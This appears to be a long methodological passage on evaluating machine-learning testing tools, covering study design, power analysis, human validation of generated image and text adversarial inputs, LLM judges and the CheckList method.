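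### How to count bugs when nobody has the full list

Researchers could plant known bugs in a classifier and measure what share of them each tester finds. For example, they might relabel all the training photographs of stop signs with stickers on them as "give way", train the classifier on the altered data, and check on separate photographs that it fails on such signs. If each classifier has five planted bugs, a tester who describes three has found 60% of them.

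In user studies, as in technical benchmarks, researchers choose which bugs to plant, and they may choose bugs that are unusually easy to spot or that suit their own tool. Every classifier also has unplanned bugs. If the study counts only the planted ones, a tester who finds another real problem, such as errors on images taken at dusk, gets no credit or is even marked as having made a false claim.

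The researchers could instead pool the bugs that all participants found, remove duplicates, and use the result as the list. If 20 testers together find 16 different real bugs and one tester found four of these, her share is 25%. This method uses naturally occurring bugs, but the pool leaves out any that nobody found, so it overstates how complete the testing was. Adding participants also enlarges the pool and lowers everybody's share, so shares from separate studies are not comparable.

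A user study can estimate how many bugs its testers missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. If one group of testers finds 12 bugs, another finds 10, and 6 bugs are found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the groups found 16 different bugs, so perhaps four remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that the groups searched independently. In practice, both groups find the obvious bugs, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

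Retesting deals with a different uncertainty, whether a claimed bug exists. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of traffic signs overall, and a tester claims that it struggles with signs that have snow on their upper half. A researcher collects 50 new photographs of such signs and finds 9 errors, or 18%. If the true error rate for these signs were also 5%, nine or more errors would turn up less than once in a thousand such samples, so the bug looks real. Ten photographs would give much weaker evidence. Two errors in ten is a higher rate, 20%, but chance alone would produce at least two about 9% of the time, so on average about one in every dozen claims of nonexistent bugs would pass.

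Retesting shows which of a tester's claims are true, but not how many bugs the tester missed. It also requires new photographs for every claim, and somebody has to decide which photographs fit a loose description like "blurry signs". Photographs from the tester's own session can't be used, because the tester came up with the claim by looking at the model's errors on them.

In the imagined study, it seems best for the group to plant a few bugs and use them to estimate how completely people search. The group should also retest every reported bug, planted or not, to find out how many are real.

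### What to record

The study's question determines its main outcome, which is the number of distinct confirmed bugs each tester finds. Other measures help explain this number and detect side effects.

| Measure | How the researchers record it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct confirmed bugs | Retest each claim and merge duplicates | "Snow" and "snow on the upper half" may be one bug or two |
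| False claims | Count claims that fail the retest | Cautious testers make few claims of any kind |
| Severity | Judges rate the likely harm and how often the situation occurs | Judges disagree, and few know real road conditions |
| Diversity | Count the different causes among confirmed bugs | The result depends on how finely the judges divide causes |
| Time | Minutes to the first confirmed bug | Leaving out testers who found none flatters a bad tool |
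| Completion rate | Share of testers who reach a set goal, such as two confirmed bugs | An easy goal hides differences |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire | High effort can reflect a bad tool or a diligent tester |
| Satisfaction | System Usability Scale | People may like a tool that finds nothing |

A user study should report each tester's false claims alongside their bug count. If one tester makes 5 claims and another makes 20, and each has 4 confirmed bugs, their bug counts are equal, but a colleague has to investigate 16 false claims from the second tester and only 1 from the first.

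The System Usability Scale (SUS) is the most common questionnaire for satisfaction with software. Brooke (1995) describes in *SUS* how he chose the ten statements from a pool of 50, keeping those that best separated a program people found easy from one they found nearly impossible. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are positive about the system and even-numbered ones are negative, so people have to read each before answering. An odd-numbered statement adds its rating minus 1 to the score, and an even-numbered one adds 5 minus its rating. An invented participant might answer as follows.

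| Statement, shortened | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt very confident | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 3 | 2 |

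The contributions add up to 28, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. This score is not a percentage, and it is close to the average of 68 that Lewis (2018) reports over 446 studies in *The System Usability Scale*. Lewis treats 80 as the mark of an above-average experience. He also reports that Excel averaged 56.5 in one large survey, which shows that a useful program can score badly. Most of this comparison data comes from office software, consumer products and websites, so comparing a testing tool's score with the baseline's score is more informative than comparing it with the average of 68.

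Statement 9 is awkward for testing tools because a tool that gives people false confidence would score well on it. This participant felt very confident, which raised her score by 10 points whether or not any of the bugs she reported were real.

NASA-TLX, which NASA developed for aviation, measures how demanding people found a task. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes its six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the original procedure, each person also picks, from every pair of ratings, the one that matters more to their idea of workload. These 15 choices determine the weights used to average the ratings. Many researchers use an unweighted average instead. In the 29 studies that compared the two versions, neither was consistently more sensitive.

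For the imagined study, the separate ratings may be more useful than the average. If the suggestions lowered mental demand but raised frustration, people may have found them helpful but slow. There is no agreed threshold for excessive workload, so the scores again need a baseline. Hart also notes that a demanding task can affect the ratings of the next one, which is another reason to balance the order of sessions. High workload can also accompany good performance, since someone may do well only by working unacceptably hard.

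### Why testers' own estimates are not enough

Participants may misjudge whether the suggestions helped them find bugs faster, so it is risky to rely on their answers, even though asking them would be much easier. The clearest evidence of this risk comes from a trial of AI programming tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers through the research organisation METR. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

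Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The measured times were also self-reported, because developers recorded how long they had spent on each task. The result still holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The developers could apparently keep a reasonable record of what they did. They misjudged how it compared with what they would have done otherwise, and nobody had done the same task both ways. A tester who says that the suggestions doubled her bug count is likewise comparing her session with an imagined one without suggestions.

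The 19% figure is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, mostly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, and by more than its figures show, but it still regards developers' own estimates of the speedup as potentially quite unreliable.

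The second experiment also shows that a no-tool baseline can become unreliable once people depend on the tool. Those who agree to work without it are no longer typical, and they may choose tasks that hardly need it. One of METR's developers finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The imagined study partly avoids this problem because nobody depends on its tool yet and the researchers choose the classifiers. It should still report how many people declined or dropped out in each condition. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, as well as fixed tasks.

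### How many participants

The number of testers a study needs depends on the size of the effect it should be able to detect. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the averages of the two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual testers vary. Suppose that testers find four bugs on average without suggestions and five with them, and that the standard deviation is two. Then $d$ is 0.5.

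With $n$ people in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, in units of the standard deviation. By the usual convention, a result is significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of studies of a useless tool. For a study to pass this mark 80% of the time when the tool does work, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors higher. So $d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

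$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.5$, this is 62.7, so the group needs 63 people per condition, or 126 in all. For $d = 0.8$, which here means 1.6 additional bugs, it is 24.5, so the group needs 25 per condition. The 80% is the study's statistical power. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, though Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) note in *Small, Medium, Large?* that critics fault such labels for ignoring context.

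Turned round, the formula shows what a small study can do. With six people per group, as in the experiment on CheckList, a tool for writing behavioural tests of language software, the smallest effect that it can reliably detect is

$$d = \sqrt{15.68 / 6} \approx 1.6$$

That is 3.2 additional bugs for testers who otherwise find four. The formula's result is slightly too low for such small groups, and an exact calculation gives about 1.8. In a study this small, a tool that helped people find 50% more bugs would usually appear not to work.

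With six people per group, the observed difference has to be at least 1.3 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the tool's favour will therefore exaggerate it by a factor of more than 2.5. When journals prefer significant results, they publish many effects that turn out to be smaller in later studies.

Small samples are normal in this kind of research. The experiments that Ko and colleagues reviewed had a median of 18 people per condition, enough to detect an effect size ($d$) of about 0.93. *SoK* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) analysed 54 papers on how developers handle security. Of the 20 quantitative studies that reported enough detail to check, 11 lacked the power to detect even a large effect. Few researchers calculate statistical power beforehand. A review of 519 experimental papers from CHI, a leading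 conference on human-computer interaction, found a power analysis in five.

A within-subjects design is the usual way to reduce the number of participants needed. If a person's scores in the two sessions correlate at 0.5, the study needs 32 people to detect a $d$ of 0.5, compared with 126 for a between-subjects design. The size of the reduction depends on that correlation, which a pilot can only estimate roughly, and carry-over between sessions is still a problem. For a study of busy engineers, the design is probably worth the risk.

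### What six people are enough for

Six participants are too few for most comparisons but can be enough to reveal common problems. Suppose 30% of engineers mistake the classifier's confidence, shown in the tool's display, for the probability that a suggestion is useful. The chance that at least one of six participants does so is $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. A researcher who watches them work and asks them to think aloud will probably see the mistake and may learn what caused it. For a problem that affects 5% of engineers, the chance falls to 26%, so six smooth sessions don't show that a tool is free of problems.

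Such a study can uncover obstacles nobody had thought to measure, and one clear case is enough to show that the misunderstanding exists. It can't establish that 30% is the right figure, or that fixing the display would raise the number of bugs found. This kind of study is also the practical way to study teams. Testing is often teamwork, since the engineer who finds a bug may not be the one who retrains the model. Ko and colleagues found no experiment in which teams used a new tool, and suggest observing teams that adopt one for a while.

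The imagined group would benefit from observing half a dozen sessions and fixing the problems found before running the experiment. Otherwise, it could use 32 engineers' time to discover a simple interface problem, such as a button that is hard to find.

### The analysis plan

Before the first session, the researchers should write down the main outcome, how they will analyse it, and their rules for excluding data. Otherwise, if a participant realises after the session that she misunderstood the task, they could easily exclude her data because her result was inconvenient. Publishing the plan in advance lets readers see such choices.

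The plan also has to use the right unit of analysis. If 32 testers each mark 100 failures, the study has 3,200 failures but only 32 testers. Treating each failure as an independent observation would greatly overstate the certainty of the result, because one energetic person can contribute hundreds of failures. Two classifiers are also a small sample, however many people test them, so repeating the study on a different model would add more evidence than recruiting a few more participants.

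Testing all eight outcomes in the table of measures raises the risk of a false positive. If the tool does nothing and the researchers test each outcome at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A simple correction divides the 5% by eight, which gives a significance level of about 0.6% for each outcome. The between-subjects study would then need 103 people per condition to detect a $d$ of 0.5, up from 63. If the researchers instead name the number of confirmed bugs as the only main outcome, they need no extra participants and can still report the other seven outcomes as leads for later work.

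Researchers should report the size of the difference with a confidence interval, as well as whether it was significant. Suppose that, with 12 people per group, testers who use the tool find one more bug on average and the standard deviation is two. The 95% interval then runs from 0.7 fewer bugs to 2.7 more. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be correct, but many readers would conclude that the tool's suggestions don't work, when the data are just as compatible with two additional bugs per tester as with none.

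## Do people agree that the reported failures are failures?

A test-input generator's failure report can be false, either because nobody can recognise the altered input or because the alteration changed the correct answer and the model's answer changed with it. False reports can outnumber real ones even when the generator usually preserves the correct answer. Suppose it alters 1,000 images, the correct answer changes in 200 of them, and the classifier misreads 5% of all images. The classifier misreads 40 of the 800 images whose answer is unchanged, and these are real failures. It reads 190 of the other 200 correctly, but the generator reports those as failures too because the answers differ from the original ones. So only about 40 of 230 reports, or 17%, are real. If the developers then cut the classifier's error rate to 1%, only about 8 of 206 reports, or 4%, are real. The reports therefore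 become less reliable as the classifier improves. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of theirs with a similar result, in which misclassified inputs were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

The main evidence on how often this happens with images comes from the same two researchers. They tested classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet) with five generators: DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which change pixels; Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which work inside a generative model; and DeepJanus. Each tool supplied 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus was not used on ImageNet because no suitable model of the objects was available. Every digit image started as a 5, and every ImageNet image started as a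 pizza.

The 220 assessors were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They chose the class that each image showed or answered that it showed none of them. Two people assessed each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded it if they disagreed about whether it was valid. On average, assessors judged 96% of the remaining handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers valid, but only 38% of the valid house numbers had kept their label. This table tracks 100 reported failures from each tool on the house-number task. The last column is approximate because it applies a published percentage to the number of valid images.

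| Generator | Assessors agreed | Judged valid | Still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

For Sinvad, the assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of those (90%) valid. Only 9% of the 67, or about 6 images, still showed a 5. Most of the others looked like proper house numbers with a different digit. A developer who accepted all 100 reports as failures and retrained on them would teach the classifier to read other digits, such as a 1, as a 5.

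The tools fail for different reasons. DeepXplore brightens or darkens some images until nobody can read them, but mostly leaves the digit unchanged in the rest. Sinvad can push its generative model outside the range of values seen in training, a problem Feature Perturbations avoids. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines because its drawing model was made for handwriting. It did much better on handwriting, with 93% of labels kept.

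I would not apply the 38% to other tasks, because the same tools kept between 83% and 100% of labels on ImageNet. Each image also had only two assessors, and each task had only one starting class, even though a 5 may turn into another digit more easily than a 0 does. The published validity rates are probably too high because they leave out the discarded images, which make up 24–32% of the house numbers and are presumably the unclear ones. However, house-number photographs are small and blurred, so people might also disagree about some unaltered ones.

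### What automated validators check

Paying two people to check every generated image is expensive, so researchers have built automated validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the validator classifies the image as unlike the training data and rejects it. DAIV sets its cut-off using a collection of unrelated images, while SelfOracle bases its cut-off on the share of ordinary images that the tester is willing to reject by mistake.

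The two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. People accepted about 88% of the images, averaged over tools and tasks in the same way, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

Both validators accepted all 19 of the generated handwritten digits that people rejected. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read. The training digits all have a perfectly black background, so a little grey noise behind a digit makes the image differ from the network's training data, though people can still read it easily. On ImageNet, the network was trained on such varied textures that it could rebuild almost anything, and both validators accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patches. Neither validator uses the label,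 so both also accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers.

Other automatic scores have the same weakness. *TestifAI* (2026), a testing method that combines several image changes, uses a standard measure of how far images depart from ordinary ones, but its examples include recognisable and unrecognisable images with equal scores. Training the validator on people's verdicts is more promising. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) does this with active learning, where people label a limited number of images that the software selects. In tests that included an industrial dataset, the resulting validator was right 97% of the time on average, at least 12.9% better than earlier ones. A new generator with new kinds of distortion would probably require people to label more images.

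### Newer image generators

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, produce much more realistic pictures than the older generators. This helps with validity, but the label can still change. The 364 assessors in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* judged images from a search that kept altering a picture until the classifier changed its answer. The researchers ran the search with small initial steps and with steps ten times larger. These are the counts for the diffusion model:

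| Task | Step | Reported failures | Judged valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | Large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Teddy bear | Small | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Teddy bear | Large | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | Small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizza | Large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On house numbers, the larger step raised reported failures by 44% but cut confirmed ones from 15 to 4. A benchmark that counts only reported failures would score the worse setting higher. Pizza images mostly stayed recognizable, probably because a pizza can vary a great deal and still be a pizza, while changing a stroke or two can turn one digit into another.

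Restraining the generator can increase the share of reported failures that people confirm. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) does this by keeping the generator's internal code closer to its average. On handwritten digits, two assessors who did not know how each image was made confirmed 44% of the failures (11 of 25) without this restraint and 80% at the best setting. The unrestrained generator needed 42 starting points per confirmed failure, while a version that adjusts the restraint as it runs needed about 11 (15 confirmed failures from 161 starting points). The samples are tiny, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

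*DILLEMA* (2025) reports the best published figure. It uses a language model and a diffusion model to alter existing test images, and assessors found that 299 of 300 altered images had kept their label. In driving scenes, roads were preserved in 92 of 93 cases, vehicles in 24 of 24 and pedestrians in 11 of 13, though 13 cases are too few to conclude much about pedestrians. However, the 300 images were a random sample of everything the tool generated, not of the failures it reported. If one label in 300 changes and the classifier misclassifies 1% of images, 300 images give about three real failures and one false one, so a quarter of the reported failures are wrong. If the classifier misclassifies 20% of images, only about one reported failure in 60 is wrong.

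Researchers have also begun to fix weaknesses in the early human checks. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets evaluators answer "Unsure" and reports the share of such answers separately instead of losing it among the discarded cases. A high share suggests nonsensical images. The paper also treats cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even if people can identify the object. Riccio and Tonella would count those images as valid, so the two studies' validity rates are not comparable.

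Using more assessors need not cost much. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) collected 2,976 judgements of 144 test cases, about 21 for each, and paid its assessors roughly €124 in total. They saw the image and prompt that the model had received, and either drew boxes around the requested objects or rejected the task as unclear. At under a euro per test case, cost is a weak reason to use only two assessors, at least for tasks that any adult can judge. Specialists such as radiologists charge more. In *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates test images from written requirements, co-authors checked the images themselves. They worked independently of one another but knew what the tool was supposed to produce.

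### Altered reviews

Text attacks typically replace words until a classifier's output changes. Readers can always see that the words are different, so researchers can't require the change to be invisible, as they do with images. They usually require it to preserve the meaning instead.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. Two judges compared altered sentences with the originals and rated each pair as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to this kind of question because two sentences that differ by a single word can seem similar but mean different things. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass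 mark. TextFooler, which had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" in one film review, averaged 3.28, and another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

The team then tightened TextFooler's automatic checks, using further human ratings to choose thresholds at which judges, on average, agreed that the meaning was preserved. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and by more than 70 percentage points on each of the five datasets. The TextFooler paper had reported higher success rates for its method than for GeneticAttack, but that lead came from looser checks. When both searches had to pass the same checks, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed far more queries to the model.

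Strict thresholds also block some rewordings that people would accept, and a rewording can change a review's meaning without changing its label. For example, a critic who dislikes the motorbike may dislike the film just as much as before. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that most of TextFooler's successes were false reports.

A much larger study separates the two. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 adults, partly through university networks and partly through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The participants judged over 3,000 texts, altered and unaltered, with at most 50 words each. The altered ones came from nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. The study used five criteria:

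| Criterion | Measure | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Readers give the text its original label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Suspiciousness | Readers think a computer altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Detectability | Changed words that readers pick out, if told how many there are | 52.4% | – |
| Grammaticality | Readers see new errors when they compare the text with the original | 40.6% | – |
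| Meaningfulness | Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| Meaningfulness | Preservation of the original meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.11 | – |

When readers did not know how many words had changed, they found 45.3% of them, counting only texts that they had already called altered.

This study is better than its predecessors because it also had readers label unaltered texts. Readers chose a different label from the official one for 28% of the altered reviews, but also for 11% of the unaltered ones, because reviews are sometimes ambiguous and official labels are sometimes wrong. The attacks therefore account for perhaps 17 of the 28 percentage points.

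The attacks also differ widely. Readers gave the original label to 55.4% of the texts from two attacks, BAE and CLARE, which is only slightly better than guessing. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from that for the unaltered reviews, although readers rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. TextFooler mostly damages the wording without changing the review's opinion of the film, so the criterion that Morris and colleagues used seems stricter than necessary for a claim about a sentiment classifier.

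A common safeguard is to limit the number of words an attack may change, but changing a single word can reverse a review's meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with more changed words looked more suspicious and were less clear. They found no effect on validity.

I have left one of the grammar results out of the table because it looks like a coding slip.

The paper reports that readers were more suspicious of texts in which they saw no grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts in which they saw some (44.6%). But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis read "yes" as "has errors", that would explain the odd result. The figures for individual attacks also suggest this misreading. CLARE has the most errors on this measure but the fewest when readers compare its texts with the originals, and the reverse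 is true of BERTAttack.

These findings cover only short English reviews and attacks that replace words. Results could differ for longer or more formal texts, or for attacks that insert or delete words.

### Passed tests that people would fail

The image and text studies mostly showed people cases that a tool had counted as failures. A test oracle can also pass a test that it should fail. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, examined a common oracle for simulated driving, which fails a test if the car leaves its lane. In their examples, one simulated car drives through a red light and another ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h, but both pass because they stay in lane.

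In one study, 50 participants watched simulated drives from two simulators, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5. They rated passed tests as safer than failed ones, which gives some support to the oracle's pass/fail verdicts. Failed tests seemed even less safe when there were obstacles on the road, a difference in severity that a pass/fail verdict doesn't capture. Obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings of passed tests, and overall, ratings did not differ significantly between the headset and the screen.

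Participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed. This may partly reflect distrust of the software, as the paper suggests, but controlling the speed also changes the test being rated. The ratings covered only two generated road layouts, one with obstacles and one without, and most participants had a background in academic computer science. The ratings also measured perceived safety rather than crash risk. Ratings like these seem more useful for finding what a rule leaves out, such as traffic lights, than for replacing the rule.

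### Language models as assessors

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to do the assessors' job. To check such a judge, they usually compare it with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 images and each calls 80 of them valid. By chance they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or 0.69. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, however often it agrees with people. Raw agreement therefore overstated how well the image validators matched people's judgments.

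On some questions, a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged whether 150 reworded prompts still meant the same. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. Agreement is higher when the question is easy to check. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, a model judged whether a description correctly identified the objects, panels and answer options in a picture. The model agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, a kappa of 0.86.

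The results are worse for harmful replies from language models under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with human labels and found that good scores on ordinary data did not guarantee good judgement of the distorted text that attacks can produce. For replies from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to people's ratings. This matters for robustness testing in general, because its purpose is to produce unusual cases. A judge therefore needs to be checked on the output of the attack under study, not just on ordinary examples.

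*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people. The model passes if it matches or beats at least half of the annotators. The procedure requires several people to judge a sample of the same cases, so a study with two assessors per image could not use it properly. None of these comparisons covers whether a generated image has kept its label, the question that caused the most trouble above.

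### When an attacker can ignore the reader

A good reply to much of this criticism of attacks is that an attacker doesn't have to produce natural inputs. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share an illegal PDF. The recipients know that someone has altered the file to get it past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept the general point. They write that the right criteria depend on the threat model, and that human judgement is essential unless the attacked system neither involves nor affects people.

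So what people must confirm depends on the robustness claim.

| Claim | Must people recognise the content? | Must the correct answer stay the same? | Must the input look unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector finds stop signs in generated snow scenes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A filter blocks hate speech after rewording | Yes | Yes | No |
| A filter blocks phishing emails after rewording | Yes | Yes | Yes, or few recipients will fall for them |
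| A filter blocks illegal copies of a document | Yes | Yes | No |
| A classifier declines to label meaningless images | No | No, since it should decline | No |

The finding that readers suspect 60% of altered texts therefore matters a lot for phishing but very little for pirated documents. Alterations that change a text's correct label are a more serious problem. If rewording turns an insult into a compliment, the filter is correct to let it through, whatever the attacker intended.

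The carmaker's claim depends heavily on where the test images come from. If a photograph shows a real stop sign covered in snow, an engineer can visit the junction and confirm that it is a stop sign, even if nobody can read it. A generated image doesn't show a real place, so its label depends entirely on what people see in it.

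## Do people find more failures with a tool than without it?

In most published comparisons, people find more failures with a tool than without it, often at least twice as many. But the studies count different things, and the largest increases are in studies that count failures rather than bugs. The tools help people write or search for tests, and people judge many of the inputs as they go, so unrecognisable images and changed labels are less of a problem than with automatic generators.

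### How CheckList works

CheckList is a method, with supporting software, for writing behavioural tests of language systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a grid that the tester fills in. The rows are capabilities, which are general language skills that most tasks require. The paper suggests ten, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, coping with typos, and working out whom "he" or "she" refers to. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a program that rates the tone of tweets about airlines.

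| Test type | What the tester expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A particular answer to a simple input | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | The same answer after an irrelevant edit | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" doesn't change the rating |
| Directional expectation | A change in a known direction, or at least none in the wrong one | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make the rating more positive |

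Testers can run invariance and directional tests on thousands of unlabelled tweets because these tests don't need the right rating for the original tweet. But a program passes an invariance test if it gives both versions the same wrong rating.

To produce many cases at once, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap. With three negations, four verbs and five things, the software generates 60 sentences. A language model can also suggest words. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret", among others, which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

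Ribeiro and colleagues first used the method themselves, on the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The three services failed between 19% and 54% of simple cases like "The food is not poor." They failed at least 90% of cases where the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These results only show what the method's inventors can find with it.

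### The list helped more than the templates

Ribeiro and colleagues' user study had 18 participants with at least intermediate experience in natural language processing, eight from industry and ten from academia. They had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that predicts whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For instance, the model should classify a question about whether it is unhealthy to eat *after* 10pm as different from one about eating *before* 10pm.

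Six people got only the instruction to explore different capabilities. Another six also got the list of capabilities with short descriptions, and the last six got the list plus the templates and word suggestions. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. Afterwards they rated the severity of what each test had revealed, from 1 (not a bug) through 3 (worth investigating and fixing) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production).

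| Average per participant | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Sum of severity ratings | 10.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The study had three conditions, so the effects of CheckList's two parts can be separated. Participants found 3.3 more bugs on average with the list alone, and another 0.7 when they also had the templates. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 40 test cases per person without help, 50 with the list and 2,700 with the templates as well. Judged by the number of test cases, the templates would appear to bring a fiftyfold improvement and the list almost none, although the list accounts for about four fifths of the additional bugs.

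This makes sense, because 198 sentences from one template mostly test one idea. People without the list of capabilities tested only typos, vocabulary, synonyms and a few questions of who did what to whom, while the other two groups covered every capability. The templates probably still helped somewhat. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without templates often tested the right concept but missed a bug because they tried too few variations.

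If the ± figures in the paper are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the list's benefit runs from about 1.4 to 5.2 bugs. For the templates it runs from about one bug fewer to 2.5 more. So even with six people per group, the list's benefit is fairly clear, but the templates' benefit could be zero or nearly as large as the list's.

Participants rated their own findings, and people who have just learned a method might rate its results generously. To check this, Ribeiro and colleagues had someone who had written no tests rate the bugs again, and the aggregate results were nearly identical. This check is useful, but it relies on one person, and totals can be similar even when raters disagree about individual bugs.

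The rating doesn't prevent double counting either. The study counts any test rated 3 or higher as a "bug", so someone who wrote two tests of the same weakness got credit for two bugs. The wider range of capabilities suggests that duplicates don't explain the whole gain. The model was also weak in almost every capability on the list, and a list of capabilities to test helps less when the system handles most of them well. In the researchers' own tests, this kind of model failed 98% of simple before-and-after pairs.

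### CheckList at Microsoft

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had public and in-house benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the tests they had written. The team came up with about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" that run words together. The team found many previously unknown bugs, planned to fix them, and wanted to keep using the method.

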